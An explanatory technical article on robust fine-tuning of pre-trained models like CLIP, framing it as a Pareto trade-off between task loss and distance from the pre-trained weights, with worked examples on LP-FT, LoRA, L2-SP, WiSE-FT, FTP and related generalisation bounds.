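# Robust fine-tuning as a trade-off between task loss and distance from the pre-trained weights

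## What fine-tuning gains and what it can lose

Robust fine-tuning means adapting a pre-trained neural network to a new task without losing the accuracy it already had on data unlike the new training set. A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. Pre-training does this on a large, varied dataset, and fine-tuning continues from the resulting weights on a smaller set of examples from one task.

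The starting weights, written θ0, are the weights when fine-tuning begins. Weight drift, written ‖θ − θ0‖, is the distance from the starting weights to the current weights θ, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each weight. For example, a network with two weights that moves from (1, 2) to (1.3, 2.4) has drifted by 0.5. The task loss is the training loss on the fine-tuning data alone. In-distribution (ID) accuracy is accuracy on held-out data of the same kind as the fine-tuning data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on the same task with a different kind of data, such as sketches when the fine-tuning data were photographs.

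Many experiments on this subject start from CLIP, an image model from OpenAI. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million images paired with text from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. For a batch of N pairs, training raises the similarity between the N images and their own captions and lowers it for the N² − N wrong pairings. The trained model can then sort images into classes with no further training. A user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a lemon", and the model predicts the class whose caption is most similar to the image. This is called zero-shot classification, and it lets researchers measure CLIP's accuracy at θ0.

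### One model before and after

In *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, Tian, Huang and Kira (2024) fine-tuned the ViT-Base version of CLIP on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on ImageNet from 67.7% to 83.7% but lowered average accuracy on four variants of ImageNet from 48.6% to 47.0%.

Fine-tuning affected accuracy differently on the four variants. On ImageNet-V2, a close imitation of the original test set, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 73.8%. On sketches it stayed at 45.5%. It fell from 30.6% to 21.4% on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, and from 56.8% to 43.1% on ImageNet-R, which consists of paintings, toys and other renditions. (The four scores after fine-tuning average 45.95%, about a point below the published average, so the average loss is probably nearer 2.6 points than 1.6.)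 A model's average can therefore change little even when it loses about a quarter of its correct answers on one variant, as happened on ImageNet-R.

The first CLIP paper already reported a version of this result. Radford and colleagues kept the image encoder frozen and trained only a new linear classifier on its features. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, while average accuracy over seven shifted datasets fell slightly. Accuracy fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R, 2.8 on sketches and 1.9 on ImageNet-A, and rose clearly only on ImageNet-V2. Fitting a new classifier to ImageNet was enough to cause some loss of robustness, so changes to the encoder's weights cannot fully explain that loss.

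Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, found that more aggressive fine-tuning settings, such as a larger learning rate, raised accuracy on the target data but could greatly reduce accuracy under distribution shift. Small changes in the settings produced large differences in robustness, and the best settings could not be identified from in-distribution accuracy alone.

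One measure of robustness is effective robustness. Among models trained only on ImageNet, ImageNet accuracy predicts accuracy on a shifted test set quite well, and effective robustness is the amount by which a model beats that prediction. A model can gain accuracy on the shifted test set and still lose effective robustness if the gain is smaller than its rise in ImageNet accuracy predicts. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023), a study of many CLIP models, found that fine-tuning on ImageNet lowered effective robustness but left a significant part of it in place for each type of network examined. Models trained on ImageNet from scratch had none.

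### The two benchmarks

Most results in this field come from ImageNet and its variants, or from DomainNet. In the ImageNet experiments, researchers fine-tune on ordinary ImageNet and test on four other datasets.

- ImageNet-V2 is a new test set whose makers closely followed the original collection process. Even so, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reported accuracy drops of 11% to 14% for existing classifiers.
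- ImageNet-A holds 7,500 unaltered photographs from 200 classes. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes the selection: the collectors deleted every image that a standard network, ResNet-50, classified correctly.
- ImageNet-R holds 30,000 renditions of 200 classes, according to *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020).
- ImageNet-Sketch has over 50,000 hand-drawn sketches covering all 1,000 classes. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) notes that in content it amounts to a subset of ImageNet-R.

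An average over these four sets is strange because it mixes a very mild shift, a set chosen to be difficult for one particular network, and two sets with overlapping kinds of shift.

*Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2018) introduced DomainNet, a dataset of about 0.6 million images in 345 categories and six domains: real photographs, clipart, paintings, sketches, infographics and Quickdraw (doodles by players of an online drawing game). The images for five of the domains came from web searches that combined a category name with a domain name, such as "aeroplane painting", and 20 paid annotators spent about 2,500 hours in total removing wrong results. Researchers fine-tune on one domain, usually the photographs, and test on the others.

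Papers differ in which test domains they use. Tian and colleagues included Quickdraw in their OOD average, where CLIP fine-tuned on photographs got only 8.4%, pulling the average down to 39.3%. In *Directional Gradient Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, Huang, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested a ResNet-50 and averaged over four domains, excluding Quickdraw. Their ResNet-50 had no text encoder and therefore no zero-shot accuracy, so it is useful for comparing fine-tuning methods but not for measuring how much accuracy fine-tuning destroyed.

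### Linear probing, full fine-tuning and feature distortion

A classifier consists of a feature extractor, which makes up nearly all of the network, and a head, the last linear layer, which turns features into class scores. Full fine-tuning updates both, while linear probing freezes the feature extractor and trains only the head.

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared full fine-tuning with linear probing on ten distribution shifts. Full fine-tuning had higher average accuracy in-distribution (85.1% against 82.9%) but lower average accuracy out-of-distribution (59.3% against 66.2%), even though it can learn any model that linear probing can.

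Their explanation is feature distortion, which a network with three weights is enough to show. Suppose the right answer is x₁ + x₂ and the network computes v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), where b₁ and b₂ belong to the feature extractor and v is the head. Pre-training has found perfect features, b₁ = b₂ = 1. The new head starts at v = 0, and every training example has x₂ = 0.

Linear probing moves v to 1, which makes the network correct for all inputs. Full fine-tuning moves v and b₁ together but leaves b₂ unchanged, because no training example involves x₂. With very small steps, training stops at about v = 0.79 and b₁ = 1.27. Their product is 1, so the training error is zero. But for an input along the x₂ axis, the output is 0.79 times what it should be.

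The general case works the same way. For a linear feature extractor B, a head v, training inputs X and targets Y, the gradient of the squared loss with respect to B is 2v(XBᵀv − Y)ᵀX. For any direction u that the training data does not cover, Xu = 0, so the gradient multiplied by u is also zero. Features therefore change only along the directions of the training data, and the head adjusts to the changed features.

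Kumar and colleagues proved a lower bound on the OOD error of full fine-tuning in this linear setting. The bound grows with the distance between the initial head and the ideal one, and shrinks as the pre-trained features get worse. With perfect features, linear probing reaches zero OOD error, but full fine-tuning from a random head never does, even if training is stopped early. In the experiments, full fine-tuning also had lower OOD accuracy than linear probing (61.3% against 67.1%), even when the team chose the stopping point and learning rate using the OOD test data.

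The proof assumes good features and test data with directions outside the training span. When either condition failed, the ranking reversed and full fine-tuning beat linear probing OOD. It won by 71% to 66% on an animal dataset when starting from a weaker pre-trained model, and by 92.3% to 82.7% on CIFAR-10.1, a near copy of the training distribution. Measurements of the features on the animal dataset gave more qualified support. Features of ID images moved by 0.0188 on average and those of OOD images by 0.0167. The OOD features moved less, as predicted, but in the linear model features outside the training span do not move at all.

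If a bad initial head causes the damage, starting from a good one should prevent it, so LP-FT runs linear probing first and then full fine-tuning from the resulting head. In the three-weight example, v is already 1 when full fine-tuning begins, so the error is zero and the weights don't change. Across the ten shifts, LP-FT averaged 85.7% accuracy ID and 68.9% OOD, better than either method alone. On the animal dataset, it moved the features about 20 times less than ordinary fine-tuning.

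LP-FT did less well in later experiments. In the ImageNet comparison by Tian and colleagues, it reached 83.0% ID and 46.6% OOD, which is below the untouched model's 48.6% OOD and hardly different from ordinary fine-tuning. The published averages of Kumar and colleagues imply about 60.6% for LP-FT on the same four variants, some 12 points above their ordinary fine-tuning. The two experiments are not directly comparable. Even their scores for plain linear probing differ by 18 points on ImageNet-R and 19 on ImageNet-A, so they must differ in model, training recipe or scoring. On DomainNet, Huang and colleagues found a modest benefit for a ResNet-50, with 36.8% OOD for LP-FT against 34.5% for full fine-tuning. Linear probing alone reached only 26.6% there, so freezing the features does not always improve OOD accuracy.

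### LoRA

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) also freezes the original weights, but it can change what every layer it is applied to computes. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed it in *LoRA* to reduce the resources needed to fine-tune large language models. Training adjusts two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as the layer's frozen weight matrix W₀. The layer then computes with W₀ + BA, up to a constant scaling factor on BA.

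If W₀ is 1,000 by 1,000 and the rank r is 4, then B is 1,000 by 4 and A is 4 by 1,000, so there are 8,000 numbers to train instead of the million in full fine-tuning. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the file for each fine-tuned version from 350 GB to 35 MB. After training, one can add BA to W₀ once, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original. Papers from 2026, such as *BaLoRA*, describe the same method.

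A begins with random values and B with zeros, so their product is zero and the model starts exactly at θ0. It then drifts during training like any other fine-tuned model. Only the stored matrix W₀ is frozen. The layer uses W₀ + BA, so the size of BA (with its scaling factor) is the weight drift. A low rank restricts the directions in which a matrix can move, but not how far. LoRA can therefore need a limit on drift as much as full fine-tuning does, and the later methods in the line described below apply theirs to LoRA by pulling the added matrices towards zero.

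### Staying near the starting weights

The pre-trained weights are known to work on a broad range of data. If fine-tuning moves them only a little, there is some reason to hope that the network's behaviour on that data also changes little. In a conference talk, *Out-of-Distribution Robustness when Finetuning Foundation Models*, Kira (2024) labelled the underlying claim a hypothesis: "unconstrained optimization to target leads to worse robustness."

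Pulling estimates towards a chosen point is an old idea in statistics, called shrinkage. In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and others used it to reduce forgetting in networks that learn several tasks in sequence. Their method, elastic weight consolidation, most heavily penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks.

The work that led to the two-objective formulation began in 2018, when Li, Grandvalet and Davoine published *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*. They objected to weight decay, the usual penalty that draws all weights towards zero, because zero is an arbitrary point for a pre-trained network and the penalty pulls the weights away from what pre-training found. Their L2-SP penalty draws the weights towards θ0 instead (SP stands for "starting point"). They wanted to improve accuracy on the target task when labelled examples were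 few, and evaluated the penalty on that basis, before it was used for OOD robustness.

In 2021 Henry Gouk and others tried different ways of measuring the distance from the pre-trained weights, and replaced the penalty on that distance with a hard limit. The same year Wortsman and colleagues introduced WiSE-FT, which does not change training but averages the pre-trained weights θ0 and the fine-tuned weights θ1 afterwards. The result is (1 − α)θ0 + αθ1, where α lies between 0 and 1, so its distance from θ0 is α times that of θ1. On five distribution shifts derived from ImageNet, WiSE-FT raised average accuracy by 4 to 6 points over earlier methods.

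A Georgia Tech group that included Junjiao Tian and Zsolt Kira throughout developed the next methods. TPGM and FTP, both from 2023, limit how far each layer can move from its pre-trained weights and learn a separate limit for each layer during training. In 2024, Tian and colleagues returned to a penalty, but applied it only to layers where moving further in the same direction would raise the task loss.

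In 2025 Huang and colleagues set these formulations side by side. L2-SP minimises a single sum, the task loss plus λ/2 times the squared drift, and someone has to choose λ. TPGM and FTP minimise the task loss subject to a limit on the drift, and the limit has to come from somewhere too. The third formulation lists two things to minimise:

min { task loss(θ), ½‖θ − θ0‖² }

It has no λ or limit, so it does not yet specify how much task loss a given amount of drift is worth.

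## Stating the two objectives and finding their Pareto front

The two objectives are the task loss L(θ) and half the squared distance from the pre-trained weights θ0, D(θ) = ½‖θ − θ0‖². Only θ0 minimises D, and it almost never minimises L as well, so we look instead for the Pareto front, the set of compromises where neither objective can be lowered without raising the other.

Weights θ′ dominate weights θ if L(θ′) ≤ L(θ) and D(θ′) ≤ D(θ), with at least one inequality strict. For instance, a network with task loss 0.3 and drift 2 dominates one with task loss 0.3 and drift 3. Weights are Pareto optimal if no other weights dominate them. The Pareto optimal weights form the Pareto set, and their (D, L) pairs form the Pareto front, which runs from low drift and high loss to high drift and low loss.

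Halving and squaring the drift doesn't change which weights are Pareto optimal, because weights with a larger drift also have a larger D. But it does change the shape of the front, which is important.

### The stationarity condition

Checking the definition of Pareto optimality directly would mean comparing θ with infinitely many other weights (Akhter, Fährmann and colleagues, 2024, *Common Pitfalls to Avoid While Using Multiobjective Optimization in Machine Learning*). The gradients of the two objectives at θ give a test that doesn't need these comparisons.

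The gradient of L is ∇L(θ), and the gradient of D is θ − θ0, which points from the starting weights straight out to the current ones. Suppose neither is zero. Scale both to length 1, add them, and take a small step in the direction opposite to the sum. If the angle between the two gradients is φ, this step lowers each objective at a rate proportional to 1 + cos φ. That rate is positive unless φ is 180 degrees. Joint improvement is therefore impossible, to first order, only where the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions:

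∇L(θ) = −λ(θ − θ0), for some λ > 0.

Where ∇L(θ) is zero, the same equation holds with λ = 0.

The L2 penalty method minimises L + λD, whose gradient is ∇L(θ) + λ(θ − θ0). Setting this gradient to zero gives the same equation, so every stationary point of the penalty method, for any λ, passes the test for the two-objective problem.

Weights that pass are called Pareto critical, which is a weaker condition than Pareto optimal, just as having a zero gradient is weaker than being a minimum. *On the Structure of Regularization Paths for Piecewise Differentiable Regularization Terms* (Gebken, Bieker and Peitz, 2021) proves that, in general, the Pareto critical set consists of the stationary points of the penalised loss for every λ ≥ 0, together with the stationary points of the penalty term itself. Squared distance has only one stationary point, θ0, so θ0 is the only Pareto critical point that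 might not solve the penalty equation for any λ ≥ 0. Gebken and colleagues describe such points as corresponding roughly to "λ = ∞".

### An example with two weights

Let the starting weights be (0, 0) and the task loss be

L(θ) = ½[10(θ₁ − 1)² + 0.1(θ₂ − 1)²].

The task loss has its minimum at (1, 1), with curvature 10 in the first weight and 0.1 in the second, so an error in the first weight raises the loss a hundred times as much as an equal error in the second. For the first weight, the stationarity condition is 10(θ₁ − 1) = −λθ₁, which gives θ₁ = 10/(10 + λ). Similarly, θ₂ = 0.1/(0.1 + λ). With λ = 1, the solution is (0.909, 0.091).

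| λ | Weights | Task loss L | Drift | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ (start) | (0, 0) | 5.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | (0.500, 0.010) | 1.299 | 0.500 | 0.125 |
| 1 | (0.909, 0.091) | 0.083 | 0.914 | 0.417 |
| 0.1 | (0.990, 0.500) | 0.013 | 1.109 | 0.615 |
| 0 | (1, 1) | 0 | 1.414 | 1 |

Each weight moves a fraction h/(h + λ) of the way to its optimum, where h is its curvature. A weight with curvature far above λ moves nearly all the way, and one with curvature far below λ hardly moves. Early drift therefore reduces the task loss much more than later drift does. Moving from the pre-trained weights to the solution at λ = 1 removes over 98% of the task loss, while the remaining drift, about a third of the total, removes less than 2%.

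The Pareto set is a curve in this example because the solution moves along the first weight and only then along the second. It would be straight if the two curvatures were equal. *Multiobjective Optimization of Non-Smooth PDE-Constrained Problems* (Bernreuther, Dellnitz and colleagues, 2023) opens with that case, in which both objectives are squared distances and the Pareto set is the line segment between the two centres. When the curvatures differ, a point on the straight line can have a much higher task loss than the Pareto optimal point with the same drift. Here, the point with drift 0.914 on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) is (0.646, 0.646), and its task loss is 0.633. The Pareto optimal point with that drift has a loss of 0.083.

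Plain gradient descent with very small steps and no penalty comes much closer to the front. When its drift reaches 0.910, its task loss is 0.0888, compared with 0.0864 on the front at the same drift. It gets this close because its early steps move mostly in the steep direction, along the weight where a given amount of drift reduces task loss the most.

In this example only one point has zero task loss, but large networks usually have many sets of weights that fit the training data equally well. Those nearest to θ0 dominate the rest. They are not necessarily the most robust, because neither objective measures OOD accuracy. In the three-weight network from the previous section, full fine-tuning reached a perfect fit with a drift of 0.83, and linear probing reached one with a drift of 1. The nearest perfect fit, v = 0.72 and b₁ = 1.38, has a drift of 0.82 and so dominates both. Yet for an input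 along the x₂ axis, its output is only 0.72 times the correct value, which is a larger error than either of the others makes. Most of this drift is in the new head, whose initial value of 0 has nothing to do with pre-training. If we count only the feature extractor's drift, linear probing has none and is the best of the three.

### A weighted sum or a limit

The two classical ways to turn two objectives into one are to minimise their weighted sum and to minimise one objective while putting a limit on the other.

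The penalty method minimises L + λD, a weighted sum of the two objectives. Dividing the sum by 1 + λ leaves the solution unchanged and gives the objectives weights of 1/(1 + λ) and λ/(1 + λ), which add up to 1. With D on the horizontal axis and L on the vertical axis, points with equal L + λD lie on a straight line with slope −λ. Minimising the sum means sliding this line down and to the left as far as it can go while still touching a point that some set of model weights can achieve. If the front is smooth at that point, its slope there is −λ.

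So λ is the rate at which the task loss falls as D grows along the Pareto front. In the λ = 1 row of the table, letting D grow by 0.001 lowers the task loss by about 0.001.

Putting a limit on drift means minimising L(θ) subject to ‖θ − θ0‖ ≤ r. This is the ε-constraint method from multi-objective optimisation. If the solution lies on the boundary of the ball, moving along the boundary cannot lower the loss, so the gradient of L has no component along it. The gradient must therefore point towards θ0, and the condition is again ∇L(θ) = −λ(θ − θ0). Here λ is the Lagrange multiplier of the limit, and its value comes from solving the problem instead of being chosen beforehand. In the example, r = 0.914 gives the weights in the λ = 1 row, with a multiplier of 1. A limit above 1.414 has no effect, and its multiplier is 0. Huang and colleagues write the limit as ‖θ − θ0‖² ≤ γ, without the half,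 which makes the multiplier λ/2.

For a convex loss, the choice between the two approaches is a matter of convenience. If we average the weights at two points on the front, convexity guarantees that the result has a task loss no higher than the mean of the two losses and a D no higher than the mean of the two Ds. The front therefore never bulges upwards between two of its points, and each point on it has a sloping line that touches the front there.

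Where the front bulges upwards, the sliding line touches the points on either side and passes underneath the bulge. No point on the bulge minimizes the weighted sum for any value of λ, but a limit on drift can still select these points.

### Why neural networks can have such fronts

The layers of a network multiply their weights together, so the loss isn't convex. Even a very small network can produce a bulge in the Pareto front. Suppose three layers share a single weight θ, so an input of 1 gives the output θ³. The target is 1, the loss is (1 − θ³)², and the starting weight is 0. Every θ from 0 to 1 is Pareto optimal, since moving towards 1 always lowers the loss and raises the drift.

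With a large λ, the global minimum of (1 − θ³)² + (λ/2)θ² is at θ = 0. As λ decreases past 2.38, it jumps to θ = 0.794, where the task loss is 0.25. No λ gives a global minimum between these two points, but limiting the distance |θ| to 0.5 gives the solution θ = 0.5, with a task loss of 0.766. The multiplier is 2.625 when this constraint is written as θ²/2 ≤ 0.125.

With a penalty strength of 2.625, θ = 0.5 is a stationary point, but it is a local maximum of the penalised loss, so gradient descent moves away from it. A penalty and a limit can therefore have the same stationarity condition and still lead to different weights.

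A stationary point can be a local minimum of the penalised loss only if the curvature of L there is at least −λ in every direction. In this network, that condition holds for θ above 0.63. The points between 0.63 and 0.794 are local but not global minima for their own values of λ, so a training run that starts near one of them could end there.

The starting weight of 0 is a special case because the gradient there is zero. The gradient at 0.1 is not zero, but a start there still leaves a gap, with the minimum jumping from about 0.13 to about 0.72 as λ changes. Fine-tuning begins at θ0, which is below the gap, and can get stuck there. With λ = 2.6, gradient descent in small steps from 0.1 stops at 0.156, where the task loss is still 0.992, although θ = 0.81 has a lower penalised loss and a task loss of only 0.22. With a start at 0.2, there is no gap. Starting closer to a good solution can thus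 remove the problem, which is some reason for optimism about well pre-trained networks.

Depth also matters. With two layers instead of three, the loss is (1 − θ²)², which equals (1 − 2D)² when θ starts at 0. This is convex in D, and θ grows continuously from 0 as λ decreases from 4.

Ersoy and Wiesner (2025), in *Geometry of Learning*, report the same pattern in trained networks. They increased the strength of ordinary weight decay until the network became useless. Networks with two or more hidden layers reached that state in a jump, while those with a single hidden layer reached it continuously. (The abstract reverses the two cases, but the main text agrees with the calculation above and with the earlier work by Ziyin, Ueda and others that it reproduces.) *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (2026) treats the problem analytically for deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear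 functions between them, and links the transitions directly to geometric structures in the loss.

A later experiment is closer to fine-tuning because its penalty can be centred on any chosen weights, as in L2-SP. In *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*, Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner (2025) trained networks with two hidden layers of 128 units to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They then raised the penalty strength in small steps, training to convergence at each one. With the penalty centred on zero, they found five pronounced jumps in the loss, and at each jump the network lost its accuracy on particular digits. The jumps occurred at the same distances from zero in three networks that started from different solutions. The main pattern remained when they moved the centre to weights near one of the jumps.

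Ersoy and colleagues also give a formula for the critical penalty strength, but it is just the stationarity condition solved for that strength. It holds at every stationary point, so it can't locate a jump by itself.

By contrast, when they centred the penalty on another trained network, the weights moved all the way from one solution to the other while the loss stayed almost constant, fluctuating by about a hundredth of the maximum loss. This is encouraging for fine-tuning, where the centre is also a trained network. But both networks had learned the same task from the same data, so there was hardly any task loss to trade against distance.

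### Tracing a whole front

*On the Treatment of Optimization Problems with L1 Penalty Terms* (Bieker, Gebken and Peitz, 2020) computed fronts for small networks without relying on a penalty. The second objective was the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which they used to favour networks with many weights at exactly zero. Their method starts with all weights at zero, where the norm is smallest. It then repeatedly steps along the tangent of the Pareto critical set and corrects the result to get back onto the set. Afterwards it discards any dominated points.

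They applied this to a network with 25 weights that classifies iris flowers. Large parts of the front were non-convex. For comparison, they trained the same network many times with Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent, using random starting points and different penalty strengths. The solutions formed two clusters, one near zero, with none in between. At a penalty strength of 0.001, a run could end in either cluster depending on its starting point. A network with 173 weights, trained to tell handwritten threes from sixes, also produced two clusters.

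This is the best direct evidence that a penalty can miss part of a network's front, but the experiment differs from robust fine-tuning. The networks were tiny, the distance was measured from zero and in a different norm, and Adam started from random weights. The optimiser may also be partly responsible for the missing middle of the front, since Bieker and colleagues think the runs with large penalties probably ended in local optima. It is still unknown whether the front for a large pre-trained network has bulges big enough to matter.

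Squaring the drift helps a little here because it can remove a bulge from the front. Any non-zero drift that is optimal under a penalty on plain drift is also optimal under some penalty on squared drift, but the reverse doesn't always hold.

### The starting weights are already optimal

The drift is zero at θ0 and positive at all other weights. No other weights can be at least as good on both objectives, so θ0 is Pareto optimal however high its task loss is. Bieker and colleagues start their method using the same argument, which shows that zero weights are Pareto optimal when the second objective is the L1 norm.

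Fine-tuning therefore begins on the front, and any first step that lowers the task loss must increase the drift. A method that accepted only steps improving both objectives would never leave the pre-trained weights.

From θ0, a gradient step with a small learning rate η lowers the task loss by about η‖∇L(θ0)‖² but raises D by only ½η²‖∇L(θ0)‖². In the two-weight example, a step with η = 0.01 leads to (0.1, 0.001), which lowers the task loss by 0.95 and raises D by 0.005. As η shrinks, the ratio of the loss reduction to the increase in D grows without bound, so the front has a vertical tangent at θ0 when D is on the horizontal axis.

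The squared penalty has zero gradient at θ0, so no finite λ keeps the weights there unless the task gradient at θ0 is also zero. An L1 distance has a nonzero slope in every direction away from θ0, so a large enough λ makes θ0 a solution.

### Are the penalty and the two-objective problem equivalent?

Huang and colleagues write that the penalty problem is "still not fully equivalent" to the two-objective one, because the latter requires minimising both objectives, whereas a penalty doesn't necessarily make the drift decrease. The penalty only makes the drift smaller than it would otherwise have been.

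Adding a penalty λD to the task loss L, where D is the distance from the pre-trained weights and λ > 0, never gives a global minimum with a larger D. Let θ* be a global minimum of L and let θ_λ be a global minimum of L + λD. The penalised loss of θ_λ is no higher than that of θ*, but its task loss is no lower, so its D is no higher.

The contrast with the two-objective problem is less convincing. Drift starts at zero, so no method can decrease it from there. Pareto optimality depends only on the final weights, not on whether both objectives fall during training. In the two-weight example, the penalty solutions for λ ≥ 0 are exactly the Pareto optimal points other than θ0.

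The two-objective problem does differ from the penalised one, but not in the way Huang and colleagues say. Its solution is a set of points, while minimising the penalised loss with a fixed λ usually gives only one of them. The set includes the pre-trained weights θ0, which no finite λ reaches when there is anything to learn. If the loss is non-convex, the set can also include points that don't minimise the penalised loss for any λ.

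Their argument does capture a difference between training procedures. They warn that removing the part of the task gradient that increases drift can cause underfitting, especially early on, when the weights are still close to θ0. This risk follows from the optimality of θ0 and is why their method begins with the unmodified task gradient.

### Common mistakes in machine learning

Akhter and colleagues listed mistakes that researchers make with multi-objective methods, using networks trained both to fit measurements and to obey a physical equation. Several of their warnings also apply to fine-tuning.

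They recommend checking that the objectives conflict, meaning that no single solution minimises both. When their measurements contained no noise, one function could satisfy both the data and the equation, and the front shrank almost to a point. The front widened as they added noise. On a harder problem, a smaller network showed a stronger conflict than a larger one because it lacked the capacity to satisfy both objectives.

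Task loss and drift always conflict in this sense unless θ0 already minimises the task loss, but the goals they stand for need not conflict. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned PaliGemma, a Google model that answers questions about images, on DomainNet photographs, using LoRA and no other protection. The weights drifted, but average OOD accuracy across the other five domains rose from 33.8% to 59.6%, with gains on all five.

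A front's convexity can be judged only on a plot with linear axes. Akhter and colleagues criticise an earlier study that reported non-convex regions on logarithmic axes, even though it had found its points with a weighted sum, which cannot in general reach such regions. The front in the two-weight example is convex, but it appears to bulge when L is plotted against D with both axes logarithmic, because its average downward slope steepens from −2.3 (between λ = 10 and λ = 1) to −4.8 (between λ = 1 and λ = 0.1).

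Points from unfinished training runs can also be mistaken for a Pareto front. In one experiment by Akhter and colleagues, the loss levelled off after about 400 passes through the data, which could have looked like convergence, but several of the models at that stage were not Pareto optimal. They suggest training to completion while watching for overfitting, then removing every point that another point dominates. This last step only compares the collected points with each other, so if every run stopped too early or settled in a poor local minimum, the remaining points can look like a front and still lie well above the real one.

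## Choosing how to measure distance from the starting weights

The two-objective problem uses Euclidean distance from θ0 as a proxy for how much the network's function has changed. How closely distance tracks that change depends on which distance measure we use.

### From weight drift to changed outputs

The simplest kind of layer multiplies its input x by a matrix. If fine-tuning changes the matrix from W0 to W, the output changes by (W − W0)x, whose length is at most ‖W − W0‖₂ times the length of x. Here ‖·‖₂ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The spectral norm is never larger than the Euclidean norm, so limiting the Euclidean distance between W and W0 also limits the change in the output.

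In a deeper network, later layers can amplify a change made in an earlier one. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, proved a bound for networks of d layers with ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers with zero. If layer i starts with the matrix Wᵢ and drifts by Uᵢ, then

change in output ≤ e · B · (‖W₁‖₂ × … × ‖W_d‖₂) · (‖U₁‖₂/‖W₁‖₂ + … + ‖U_d‖₂/‖W_d‖₂)

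for every input of length at most B, as long as no layer's relative drift ‖Uᵢ‖₂/‖Wᵢ‖₂ is above 1/d.

This is probably the best theoretical argument for limiting drift, because it holds for any input of that length, whether it is a photograph or a sketch. The predicted class stays the same if every class score moves by less than half the gap between the pre-trained model's top two scores, so a small enough drift would preserve every correct OOD answer that the pre-trained model gives by a clear margin.

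The bound is usually far too large for this. If ten layers each have a spectral norm of 2 and each drifts by 1%, the product of the norms is 1,024, and the bound allows the output to change by up to 278 times the length of the input. A change that large would require every layer to stretch its input as much as it can, which rarely happens with real inputs.

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) found an extreme case of this gap in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, where they calculated a similar layer-by-layer bound on how strongly a transformer's output reacts to its input. (Transformers are the type of network behind most language models and the ViT version of CLIP.) For a model with 145 million weights that matched the accuracy of an ordinary transformer, the bound was 10²⁶⁴, yet the largest activation on a batch of 393,000 tokens was only 160. Standard transformers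 have no finite bound of this kind over all inputs, because of their self-attention layers.

### The Lipschitz argument for FTP

Tian, Smith and colleagues (2023) give a different account in *Fast Trainable Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning*, linking the weights to the features they produce. A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. Let h₀ be the pre-trained model, h_f the fine-tuned one, and Δh = h_f − h₀ the difference between their outputs. If h₀ is L₀-Lipschitz and Δh is L_d-Lipschitz, then h_f is (L₀ + L_d)-Lipschitz by the triangle inequality. If L_d is small, the fine-tuned model is hardly more sensitive to input changes than the pre-trained one.

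For a single linear layer, we can enforce a chosen L_d by limiting how far the weights drift from W0. If we measure changes in both input and output by their largest entry, it is enough to scale down each row of W − W0 until its absolute values sum to at most L_d. FTP's projection step does this.

The argument covers only sensitivity to small changes in an input, such as a little added noise. OOD robustness also involves larger changes, such as from a photograph of a lemon to a sketch of one. The argument doesn't constrain the layer's bias b either, because b cancels when we subtract the outputs for two inputs. Adding 100 to the bias of one class could make the model predict that class for every image, and L_d would still be zero.

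The step from one layer to a whole network is also loose, as Tian and colleagues acknowledge, because the layers' Lipschitz bounds multiply. If each of fifty layers has L₀ = 1 and L_d = 0.1, the bound is 1 for the pre-trained network and 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, for the fine-tuned one.

A more basic limitation, which also applies to the Neyshabur bound, is that keeping outputs close to the old ones preserves wrong answers along with right ones. PaliGemma's OOD accuracy could not have risen 26 points after fine-tuning if its outputs had not changed.

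### The generalisation bound of Gouk and colleagues

Gouk, Hospedales and Pontil (2020), in *Distance-Based Regularisation of Deep Networks for Fine-Tuning*, asked how much worse a fine-tuned model can do on new examples than on its training examples. Their answer uses the maximum absolute row sum, or MARS, which is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of a matrix. Suppose the MARS norm of layer j is at most Bⱼ both before and after fine-tuning, and its MARS distance from the starting weights is at most Dⱼ. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

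expected loss ≤ training loss + K · (Σⱼ Dⱼ/Bⱼ) · (Πⱼ 2Bⱼ) / √m + 3√(log(2/δ)/2m),

where m is the number of training examples. K = 4√(log 2d) · cρC depends on the input dimension d, the number of classes c, the Lipschitz constant ρ of the loss and the largest input value C. Fine-tuning has little influence on the product of the Bⱼ, which comes mostly from pre-training, but it does control the Dⱼ. Halving every Dⱼ halves the middle term.

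The proof assumes a feed-forward network with 1-Lipschitz activations, a loss between 0 and 1, and starting weights that don't depend on the fine-tuning data. It also assumes that new examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. The theorem is therefore only about ID accuracy, and doesn't apply when a model is trained on photographs and tested on sketches.

The bound is too large to be useful as a number, even for ID accuracy. In a network of fifty layers, the factor of 2 for each layer alone comes to about 10¹⁵, and it would take around 10³⁰ training examples to cancel that. Gouk and colleagues say that their bounds are too loose for guarantees or for choosing between models, and they use the theory to compare distances instead. Their second theorem gives the corresponding bound for the Euclidean norm. Unlike the MARS bound, it grows with the resolution of the images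 inside a convolutional network.

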